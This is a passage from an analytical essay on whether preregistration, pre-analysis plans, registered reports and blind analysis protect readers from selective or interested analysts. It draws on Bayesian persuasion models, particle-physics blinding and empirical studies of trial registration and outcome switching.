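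Whether a reader needs a date depends on whether they can see all the figures the analyst chose from. The auditor has both the weekday and the weekend figures, and can correct the p-value for a search across the two without knowing which one the analyst looked at first. The council sees only the weekday figures, so it needs some assurance that the analyst would have reported them whatever the results were.

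Stopping rules are harder, because Mayo and many Bayesians disagree about whether they matter even to a reader who has all the data. A researcher who keeps adding participants until a test is significant can publish every observation, but the observations do not reveal whether the researcher would have continued if the last test had failed. Under the likelihood principle, data count only through how probable each hypothesis makes them, so Bayesians who accept it regard the stopping plan as irrelevant. Mayo objects that testing repeatedly raises the chance of wrongly declaring an effect, and that their measure of evidence does not reflect this. A Bayesian's probabilities remain right on average under any stopping rule if the initial probabilities were right. A reader who distrusts those initial probabilities has a reason to ask for the stopping plan, even with all the data.

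### When the reader cannot see the selection

Stopping rules aside, most of the conflict between Keynes and the predictivists goes away once we ask what evidence the reader has. The council has no injury counts, only a report of a fall in injuries from a company with a stake in the result, and the probability of that report depends on how the company chose its baseline.

When the cameras do nothing, the company committed to the 2023 baseline reports a fall half the time, while the company free to use 2021 instead reports one two-thirds of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that working cameras always bring injuries below the count for every earlier year, and that the council initially gives the cameras a 50% chance of working. The council should raise that probability to 67% if the committed company reports a fall, but only to 60% if the free company does. The auditor can see that there were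 100 injuries in 2024 and 80 in 2021, so under the same assumption about working cameras, the auditor would conclude that these do not work, regardless of when the company chose its baseline.

The council's calculation is an ordinary Bayesian one, so Howson's premises still hold. They apply to all the evidence a reader has, and the council's evidence includes the company's selection. In the encyclopedia's terms, this is weak predictivism, the view that prediction matters as a sign of something else. White himself called that view uncontroversial. Strong predictivism, which holds that prediction is better in itself, has far fewer defenders.

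In *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020) doubts that a record of the order of events adds anything once researchers explain their choices clearly and share their data and materials. This is largely correct for the auditor. Clear explanations alone would not help the council, because the company had a clear reason for choosing 2023. Open data would help if the council had the time and skill to try the other baselines.

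A record made in advance can also reveal omissions that have little to do with when anyone formed a hypothesis. Choi describes a paper reporting 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. If the preregistration specified 35 tosses, a reader knows to ask about the other 15, and the pattern may well exist only because someone left them out.

But the record has to be genuine. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" what the experiment will show. Even a genuine record doesn't rule out selection at an earlier stage. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that researchers who know which designs tend to produce novel results can choose one of those and preregister it faithfully.

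Conduct that the reader cannot see can even count against prediction. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated. A researcher who has publicly forecast a result has a motive to make the data agree, while one who fits the hypothesis to the data can leave the data alone. This worry is serious when the analyst collects the data, but much less so when the police collect them, as in the town.

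### Weak theories

Readers may learn little from a test of a vague theory, even if they are sure that nobody selected anything. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, use this point against two arguments for preregistration. The strong argument is that it solves statistical problems, such as the rise in false positives from running many tests. They reply that what a test reveals depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that better statistics do little for a theory only loosely connected to the model. The weak argument is that preregistration nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods, but Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect that it will.

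Had Beall and Tracy preregistered days 6 to 14 and both colours for their study of red and pink shirts, their p-value would have been sound. But nothing in the theory singles out day 6, so if the prediction had failed, its defenders could still have tried days 10 to 17. A success would have been evidence of a pattern in what women wear, and much weaker evidence that evolution explains it. *Arrested Theory Development*, a 2021 paper by Szollosi and Chris Donkin, says that good theories are "hard to vary", meaning that nobody can easily adapt them to explain whatever turns up. General relativity had no parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to match Mercury's orbit, so it hardly matters that astronomers measured the orbit first.

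Szollosi and colleagues take their case against the strong argument too far, however. Lakens (2025) quotes them as saying that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary", so that the statistical problems become irrelevant. That follows only if the theory leaves the analyst no choice of comparison to abuse. By their own diagnosis, psychology's theories are flexible, so analysts do have a choice, and false positives result. Preregistration can still help a reader judge whether there is a pattern for any theory to explain, even though it cannot make a vague theory precise.

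This benefit is narrower than some supporters of preregistration promise, but close to what its more careful defenders claim. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues say it reduces flexibility that researchers fail to notice, and so gives a better sense of how uncertain a finding is. In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Daniel Lakens adopts Mayo's standard and says the aim is to let others judge how severe a test was.

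On the weak argument, Gelman offers a personal counterexample. In *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025), he compares preregistration to an architect's scale model because it helps him form expectations, choose a more sensible design and notice when a result is surprising. He mainly means simulating fake data before collecting real data, which takes far more work than filling in a form. His experience shows that planning can improve a researcher's thinking, but not that requiring everyone to file a plan would do the same.

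In the town's case, better theory would not replace commitment. No theory of road safety determines which earlier year to compare with 2024, so the company would still have to choose a baseline.

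## How much does commitment protect a reader from an interested analyst?

If the council makes the company choose its baseline before the 2024 counts exist, the company can no longer pick whichever baseline shows a fall. In economists' models, how much a reader gains from such a requirement depends on what the reader can see, what the analyst knows, and above all whether the reader can check that the commitment came before the results.

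### Interpretations chosen to fit the data

The council's problem so far has been seeing too little. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) show in *Using Models to Persuade* that an interested analyst can also mislead a reader who has all the data, by choosing how to interpret them. In their theory, an interpretation gives the probability of the data under each possible state of the world, such as "the cameras work" and "the cameras do nothing". The reader starts with a prior belief about the states and their own interpretation. After the data arrive, the analyst proposes another interpretation. The reader adopts it if it makes the data at least as probable as their own did, and then updates by Bayes' rule.

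This limits how far the analyst can shift the reader's beliefs. Let *p* be the prior probability of the state the analyst wants the reader to believe in, and *d* the probability of the data under the reader's own interpretation. Under the analyst's interpretation, let *a* be the probability of the data in that state, and *m* the overall probability of the data.

1. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new belief is *p* × *a* / *m*.
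2. *a* is a probability, so it is at most 1.
3. *m* must be at least *d*, or the reader will reject the interpretation.
4. The new belief is therefore at most *p* / *d*.

Suppose the council has all the police counts and believes there is a 20% chance that the cameras work. If counts like these had a 50% probability under the council's own interpretation, the company can raise the council's belief that the cameras work to at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If they had only a 20% probability, the limit is 0.2/0.2, or 100%, so the company can make the council certain.

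The company would most like to claim that such counts always occur when cameras work and never occur otherwise. Because the council thinks there is a 20% chance that cameras work, this claim gives the counts a probability of 20%. A council whose own interpretation gave the counts a probability of 50% will reject the claim as too good to be true. To match that 50%, the company has to concede that useless cameras would produce such counts 37.5% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). A council whose own interpretation gave the counts only 20% will accept the company's preferred claim, since the theory resolves ties in the analyst's favour.

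Readers are therefore easiest to mislead when the data have surprised them. More data can make this worse, because a long record that is open to many interpretations will look improbable under any single one. Even a reader who already has the right interpretation may give it up. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who correctly assumes a constant success rate, and initially considers every rate equally likely, puts the chance of another success at 57%. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the investor's estimate rises to 80%. The investor accepts this false story because the record has a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with 1.7% under the true one.

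Hearing from an opponent of the cameras as well wouldn't necessarily bring the council closer to the truth. Competing persuaders have to offer interpretations that fit the data better and better, and an interpretation under which the data were certain to occur gives no reason to change one's mind. The council may end up back at 20%, having learned nothing from the counts.

All this assumes that the reader doesn't allow for the analyst having seen the data first. In a simple case, injuries can only rise or fall, and the council's own interpretation gives each a 50% chance. If injuries fall, the company says that this is what working cameras produce, which raises the council's belief to 40%. If injuries rise, the company says that traffic was growing and injuries would have risen much further without the cameras, which also raises the belief to 40%. But nobody should expect to become more confident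 whatever the result, because the average of the possible later beliefs has to equal the present one.

A company that had to submit one interpretation beforehand could not do this. If it chose the one under which a fall raises the council's belief to 40%, a rise would lower that belief to zero, and the average would be 20%, as it should be.

The protection disappears if the company may submit several interpretations. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who submits several without knowing what the reader will observe. The camera company could submit both of its stories, one giving a fall slightly more than a 50% chance and the other doing the same for a rise. The council would then find the first more convincing after a fall and the second more convincing after a rise, and its belief would reach nearly 40% either way. A plan that lists several acceptable baselines has the same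 weakness.

Banning tailored interpretations can also hurt the reader. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, considers a reader who accepts an interpretation in advance only if it leaves the overall probability of each piece of news unchanged. The reader and the persuader can both gain if the persuader is instead allowed to interpret each piece of news separately, even when the interpretations contradict one another.

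### A slanted test announced in advance

An analyst who commits publicly and hides nothing can still get the decision they want surprisingly often, even from a perfectly rational reader. The best-known demonstration comes from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011.

A prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must by law report the full outcome.

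The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
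|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals the truth | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best design | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 60% | 70% |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Nobody has deceived the judge, but the judge does only as well on average as with no investigation. Commitment stops the prosecutor from adapting the report to the result, but it leaves them free to choose a test that suspects fail too easily.

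The judge avoids harm only by knowing how often the investigation incriminates innocent people. A reader may not be able to learn the equivalent rate from a preregistration. Suppose the camera company commits in 2023 to using that year as the baseline because it expects the roadworks to raise the count. The time stamp shows that the company didn't switch baselines, but the council also needs to know how often useless cameras would pass the test. This is a more precise version of Maziarz's worry about convenient designs.

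### What a plan adds

Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, study a reader who can't tell which results an analyst has left out. The reader might be a drug regulator, and the analyst a company that always wants approval. The analyst can hide results but not falsify them. Events happen in this order:

1. The reader commits to a rule that fixes the decision for every possible plan and report.
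2. The analyst files a plan, drawing on private knowledge of which experiments are feasible and which effects are likely.
3. The analyst sees the results and chooses which to report.
4. The reader applies the rule.

A plan is useful only if the reader and the analyst have conflicting interests and the analyst knows something the reader doesn't. If they wanted the same decision, the analyst could explain everything afterwards and the reader could believe it. The reader must also be unsure which results exist. Suppose a company wants a contract from a town council. If the council knew the company had completed trials in exactly two other towns, it could demand both results and refuse the contract otherwise. But trials sometimes fall through, so the company can drop a bad result and claim it never finished that trial.

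A workable rule must never penalise the analyst for reporting more results, because the analyst would respond by leaving the extra ones out. Kasy and Spiess prove that without a plan, the decision also can't draw on the analyst's expertise, because an analyst who has seen the results will claim whatever expertise suits them.

Their main example has two experimental sites, which could be the company's two trial towns. The council thinks the company had a 90% chance of completing the trial in the first town and 50% in the second. Each completed trial yields an estimate with the same standard error, and the council uses a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column of the table assumes the true effect in each town is twice the standard error.

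| Council's rule | False positives if cameras do nothing | Detection rate if cameras work |
|---|---|---|
| Take whatever the company reports at face value | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both towns | 2.3% | 40% |
| Look only at the first town | 4.5% | 57% |
| Have the company name its completed trials before seeing results, then require all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

With a plan, the council detects working cameras almost as often as it would if it believed every report, while keeping false positives below 5%. The contrast grows with the number of possible results. Kasy and Spiess find that with ten sites, when there is no effect, a reader who takes reports at face value still sees one nearly half the time. A reader who insists on all ten results would detect a real effect less than 5% of the time.

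The best plan specifies one valid test that uses every result the analyst might obtain. The analyst chooses the test because they know more than the reader about where an effect is likely to appear. The reader only has to check that the test's false-positive rate is acceptable, then run it, assuming the worst about any missing results.

Assuming the worst works here because the council can safely decline the contract. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, shows how the same caution can fail when no option is safe. Suppose 50 of 100 patients received a treatment and 10 of them recovered, as did 5 of the 50 untreated patients. A policymaker who sees only these totals and judges each option by its worst case assumes that the untreated patients would not have recovered with treatment, and that the treated patients would not have recovered without it. Treating everyone then produces at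 least 10 recoveries and treating nobody at least 5, so the policymaker treats everyone.

The researcher has left out that the patients belong to two groups of equal size. In one, nobody recovered with or without treatment. In the other, 5 of the 10 untreated patients recovered, and 10 of the 40 treated patients did. If the policymaker had seen this, they would have expected 25 recoveries per 100 people without treatment and 12.5 with it.

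Rosenthal proves that a researcher can steer such a reader to any option by disclosing nearly everything, if all the options have the same worst case. Knowing what the researcher wants doesn't help the reader. A plan can help by constraining what the researcher discloses, or by making omissions visible. If the researcher had promised results for each patient group in the plan, the policymaker would have known to ask for them.

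### Verifying that the plan came first

The plan's advantage over the other rules disappears if the council can't verify when the company wrote the plan. A company that sees the results first will name only the trials that help its case. Relying on its plan is then no better than taking its report at face value, and the false-positive rate returns to 7.5%. A council that realises this will ignore the plan and look only at the first town, so it will detect working cameras 57% of the time instead of 72%. Kasy and Spiess's case for requiring plans depends on the assumption that the analyst demonstrably sent the plan before seeing any data.

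To establish this, the council needs to know when the company first had access to the results, as well as having a time stamp on the plan. A time stamp alone is not enough, since Douglas and Magnus's secretive scientist could have obtained one too. The council can be fairly confident about a plan filed in 2023, before the 2024 injuries had happened. It should be less confident about a plan for trials that the company ran itself. The same doubt arises when an AI developer has used a model internally before filing a test plan.

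Readers are often only partly confident that a commitment is real. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever message the country's leader prefers. A firm reading the publication can't tell which it has received. The paper treats Kamenica and Gentzkow's case as the one in which the bank is fully credible.

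Suppose the judge has the same doubt about the prosecutor, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the prosecutor has replaced the investigation's findings with a declaration of guilt. Under the earlier design, someone reported as guilty would have only a 44% chance of being guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone. To win convictions again, the prosecutor would have to make the genuine investigation stricter, so that it incriminated two in seven innocent people rather than three in seven. If the chance of replacement were above three in seven, the judge would acquit everyone even if the genuine investigation made no mistakes.

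An analyst with an honest plan has good reason to spend money or effort proving that it is honest, because a sufficiently suspicious reader will otherwise treat it as worthless.

### When a plan is worth its cost

The models above assume that plans cost nothing. In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2024, revised 2025), Jagadeesan and Viviano ask what a journal should do when careful research is expensive for researchers. Suppose a preregistered experiment costs a researcher 40% of what a publication is worth to them, and an observational study costs 10%. Researchers will run the experiment only if the journal publishes such experiments at least 40% of the time. To reach that rate, the journal may have to publish many results that wouldn't change any reader's decision.

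If readers' attention is scarce enough, the journal does better to accept observational studies, even though researchers will manipulate some of them. Its best rule for these studies sets a higher bar for guaranteed publication than it would use if manipulation were impossible. Just below that bar, the journal publishes some results at random, which reduces the reward for exaggerating. Some slight exaggeration remains under this rule because it does little harm, and eliminating it would require the journal to reject useful results or publish useless ones.

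These conclusions assume that readers take published findings at face value, that larger exaggerations are worse for the researchers who make them, and that researchers won't do a study unless they expect to gain from it. The last assumption matters most for applying the result elsewhere. An academic may well abandon a project if a journal demands an expensive experiment, but a company whose contract is worth far more than the trial will probably run it anyway. The council therefore has little reason to waive the requirement on these grounds.

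Even where plans are compulsory, an analyst can fill one with many tests and hope that some succeed by chance. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, work out how strict a regulator should be with a company that preregisters everything and reports it all. When none of a company's treatments works, running the trial should not be profitable. If the trial costs *C*, each approval is worth *b*, and the company tests *J* treatments at a significance level of α, its expected gain from false positives is *b* × *J* × α. Setting this equal to the cost gives:

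α = *C* / (*b* × *J*)

Suppose a trial of one drug costs $5 million and an approval is worth $100 million. The right significance level is then 5%. If the company can add a second drug at no extra cost, the level should fall to 2.5% for each, which is the standard Bonferroni correction. If the second drug doubles the cost of the trial, the level should stay at 5%, because the company pays in full for its extra chance of a lucky result.

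Real trials fall between these cases. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Viviano and colleagues use published drug trial costs to estimate that a 5% significance level for one test should fall to 3.2% for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three. A common correction that ignores costs would give 2.5% and 1.7%. The calculation assumes that the regulator knows roughly what trials cost and what approvals are worth, and that the company can't change its list of tests after seeing the results.

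### Plans that analysts want to abandon

Kasy and Spiess argue that an analyst working alone doesn't need a plan, since people whose preferences stay consistent over time have no reason to cheat themselves. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that many standard statistical rules don't provide that consistency. An analyst with no stake in the answer may choose a rule for good reasons and have good reasons to drop it after seeing the data.

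The problem arises with rules that guard against the worst case. Suppose the town's analyst plans to take 100 speed readings and estimate the share of drivers who are speeding. The analyst wants the rule whose average squared error is smallest under the worst possible true share. That rule adds five imaginary speeders and five imaginary non-speeders to the data before calculating the share. If none of the 100 drivers is speeding, the estimate is 5/110, or about 4.5%. An analyst who already thought that speeding was rare on this road will want to report something closer to zero.

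Lim and Park prove that worst-case rules of this kind give the same answers as a Bayesian analysis that starts from the least favourable prior, the one that makes the problem hardest. In the speeding example, the imaginary drivers represent that prior. Before filing a plan, an analyst can therefore ask, for each plausible result, whether they would be willing to act as if they had held that prior all along. If they wouldn't, they will probably want to abandon the plan if that result occurs.

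A Bayesian with a single prior never wants to depart from their plan after seeing the results, because the best plan beforehand is also the best action afterwards. For analysts who can't specify a full prior, Lim and Park propose choosing a rule by working backwards. The analyst first decides what they would want to do after each possible result, then evaluates the whole plan using only their beliefs about which results are likely. Lim and Park call a rule credible when the analyst will not want to depart from it, as is the case for a rule chosen this way.

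Credibility in this sense protects a reader from an analyst who would later want to abandon the plan, but not from one with a conflict of interest. The camera company could work backwards and choose a plan to report whichever baseline shows a fall. It would never want to abandon that plan, so the council still has to decide which plans to accept.

Readers can also break their commitments. Lim and Park mention a regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data satisfy it. In Kasy and Spiess's model, the reader has to commit first, and the analyst's good behaviour depends on that commitment. If the council renews the contract even though the report omits one of the promised trials, the company has no reason to include an unfavourable trial next time.

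## How does preregistration work, and does it deliver?

Preregistration protects readers better when the filed plan specifies more of the researchers' choices and when someone compares it with the finished study.

### Entries, plans and registered reports

The simplest record is an entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which a 1997 US law created. Researchers registering a trial there state its purpose, its design, who may take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measure they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Naming it in advance makes it harder to switch measures later, but two teams with identical entries could still exclude different patients or adjust for different variables.

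A pre-analysis plan also commits researchers to a statistical analysis in advance. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, describe how much these plans vary, from a short list of regressions to a complete plan that sets out what the researchers will do after every possible result. In a complete plan for a deworming trial, for example, researchers might write that if school attendance rises, they will check whether the gain lasts into the next year, and if attendance doesn't rise, they will look at anaemia and weight. Hardly any researchers write a complete plan. The plan for one experiment on sleep among the urban poor ran to 31 pages and still left an analysis open, because the researchers couldn't tell beforehand how participants would respond to part of the design.

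For a registered report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect or analyse the data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal either rejects it or promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. After the study is done, reviewers read the finished article.

| Record | What it fixes | Who reviews the methods beforehand | Who compares it with the article |
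|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Purpose, design and main outcomes | Usually nobody | Any reader who takes the trouble |
| Pre-analysis plan | Also data cleaning, exclusions and statistical models | Usually nobody | Any reader who takes the trouble |
| Registered report | Also the journal's decision to publish | The journal's reviewers | The journal's reviewers |

The word "preregistered" can mean different things. Psychologists generally use it for a study with a plan, but in economics it may mean only a registry entry, as Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* The American Economic Association opened its registry in 2013 and asks for little detail. About half of those who register attach a plan, and nobody vets it. In their articles, authors normally give the registration number without saying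 whether there is a plan.

### Hiding the answer

Physicists often use a different method, blind analysis, which lets analysts work with the data while hiding the result from them. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example from the 1930s. Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he calculated from the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he had finished the rest of the analysis and was ready to publish. Until then he couldn't know whether a correction brought his answer closer to the accepted value.

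Modern experiments use software to hide results from the physicists analyzing them. The KTeV collaboration, which measured a small asymmetry in particle decays, had its program add a secret constant to the result; the program might also reverse the result's sign. The physicists could see that a change in the analysis had moved the answer, but not in which direction. They uncovered the true value a week before announcing it. In a search for a rare event, physicists can instead hide the part of the data where the event would appear until they have fixed their selection rules and estimated how many false signals to expect.

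The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory by about 3.5 standard deviations, so the physicists knew which result would be exciting. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that the clock that timed the detectors ran at a secret frequency, shifted by an amount in the range of 25 parts per million. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true value, and they revealed it once the members had agreed unanimously that the analysis was ready. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the experiment's final precision as 127 parts per billion. A shift of 25 parts per million is about 200 times as large, more than enough to hide whether the result agreed with theory.

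Blinding works only if the analysts accept the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires a collaboration to agree beforehand to keep the result without changing any step of the analysis; otherwise, the analysis is not fully blind. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception for mistakes that it would be stupid to leave in, for example if every candidate in a dark matter search turned up at midnight on the first Saturday of the month.

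The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in a 2015 essay in *Nature* that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should adopt blind analysis too. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun said that researchers could keep analysing the data after lifting the blind, provided they labelled the later analyses "post-blind" and treated them as less credible. Some medical researchers had objected that a blinded team might miss harm to patients. MacCoun proposed that a separate team monitor safety with the real data.

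*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) reports an experiment in which 120 teams answered the same questions using the same dataset. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and 59 developed theirs on an altered copy of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and on fewer points when they did, probably because a team that has handled realistic data can foresee problems that would surprise someone planning without it. Both methods took about the same time, although the organisers had expected blinding to be faster. The experiment compared how well teams kept to their plans, and fewer deviations do not necessarily mean more accurate answers.

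Blinding requires someone other than the analyst to hold the real data. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which makes the case for blinding in psychology, gives this job to a data manager. Hiding only the final result may not be enough. If the police withheld only the 2024 injury count from the camera company, the company would still choose 2023 as its baseline, because that year's count of 124 is the highest of the earlier years and makes any later figure look better. The police would have to disguise the earlier counts as well. Physicists at the BABAR experiment hid the number they were measuring, but its rough size was visible in their graphs, so they scrambled those too. Physicists looking for a new particle of unknown mass don't know where in the data it will appear, so they can't hide that region, although Roodman thinks such searches may be the most prone to bias.

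### Heart trials before and after 2000

If analysts produce false positives by choosing their assumptions late, studies that commit early should report fewer successes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

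Because registration and date coincide so exactly, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the gap. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some of the alternatives. Tougher comparisons probably didn't cause it, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. Nearly all the later trials had industry money or donated drugs, which should have made favorable results more likely. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish that registration caused the change.

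The trials also changed in what they measured, but this explains little of the gap. About half of the earlier ones judged a treatment by an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which is often easier to shift than the number of heart attacks. Yet among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, the number finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The dates raise a more serious doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many were probably under way before anyone registered them.

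The best evidence that registration had an effect comes from within the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have reported success in about half the trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%. Choosing outcomes selectively could therefore have produced a rate like the earlier one, but these figures don't show how many of the earlier investigators did so. Most of the earlier articles named a primary outcome, but without a registry entry a reader can't check when the investigators chose it.

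The fall to 8% may also reflect which trials this institute chose to fund. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials from across medicine, found that 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced drug trials' tendency to favour their sponsors. They also cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015), who found no change in the p-values near the significance cut-off after medical journals introduced such requirements. These findings could both be right if sponsors lost the chance to switch outcomes or leave whole trials unpublished, while researchers kept enough freedom to push a borderline result past the cut-off.

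### Psychology and economics

The gap in psychology is about as large. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary articles and 71 registered reports. That hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

A complete record of research could hardly show a 96% success rate. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that a study will detect a real effect four times out of five. At that power, they would succeed only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis they tested were true. Many failures must therefore have gone unpublished or been turned into successes during the analysis.

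It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from early commitment. A journal that accepts a registered report cannot later reject it for a null result, so the format would lead to more published null results even if nobody had ever p-hacked. Researchers may also reserve the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as disputed findings they want to retest.

A large replication project gives a rough check on that last explanation. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*, reports successful replications of 151 out of 274 positive claims (55%) from papers dated 2009 to 2018. At the same rate, about 53% of the ordinary psychology articles would contain a positive result that replicates, which is much closer to 44% than to 96%. The two samples cover different fields, and a replication can fail for several reasons, but the comparison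 suggests that unusual hypotheses account for only a small part of the gap.

Preregistration seems to do less when a journal hasn't promised to publish the study whatever its result. *Preregistration in practice* compares 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The researchers expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its result is null, so null results may be missing from both groups.

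In economics, Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked mainly at results close to the 5% significance threshold. If researchers push borderline results over the threshold, or journals prefer results that cross it, unusually many will lie just above it and unusually few just below.

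Registration by itself made no detectable difference. Near the significance threshold, the share of significant results was about 2 percentage points lower in the 83 registered trials than in the unregistered ones, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.449). But among the registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in the 44 that had a pre-analysis plan than in the 39 that didn't. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that, among registered trials with a plan, a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one, compared with 2.09 times as likely among those without a plan.

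Problems with the registry entries may explain why registration alone achieved so little. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the entry didn't mention, and eight articles contained no registered outcome. Some entries listed only "health outcomes", which would cover almost anything. Many entries also came late. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its entry preceded the trial's planned end, but only 29 articles had entries that preceded the trial's start.

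The benefit of having a plan is less certain than the 10-point difference suggests. Researchers chose whether to write one, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan also did not differ significantly from unregistered trials, although they should have done better if plans reduce p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the kinds of researchers who register may explain this. They call the whole comparison exploratory because it wasn't in their own plan. Their results support ignoring a bare registration number more strongly than they support trusting a plan.

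### When nobody compares the plan with the article

Researchers can register one set of outcomes and report another. In late 2015 the COMPare project checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they say so and explain why. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, counted openly declared changes as correct reporting but still found that 58 of the 67 trials broke the standard. The articles correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes.

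Most of these lapses concerned secondary outcomes, but 13 trials left out a primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not examine whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite a review that included eight earlier studies of this question, which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another journal considered switching outcomes acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours, which is a lot to ask of a doctor reading an article but reasonable to expect of a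 journal that has publicly endorsed the standard.

Psychologists did no better in the early years of preregistration. From 2015, the journal *Psychological Science* gave articles a badge if their authors had preregistered, without reviewing the plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) looked at the first 38 plans. They set aside 11 because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan fully and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one undisclosed deviation, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

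Those numbers don't measure how much the changes mattered. One team had planned to test 80 children but tested 81 because of a recruiting mistake. The team disclosed this, but if it hadn't, Claesen and colleagues would have counted it the same way as a change of statistical model. Unplanned exclusions are more worrying, since Simmons and colleagues had shown how easily researchers can justify whichever cut-off suits them.

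In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted an article that had recommended preregistration. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) had reported a high replication rate for a set of new findings and argued that this rate justified confidence in "rigor enhancing methods". The 17 authors included prominent advocates of preregistration, among them the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which created the badges.

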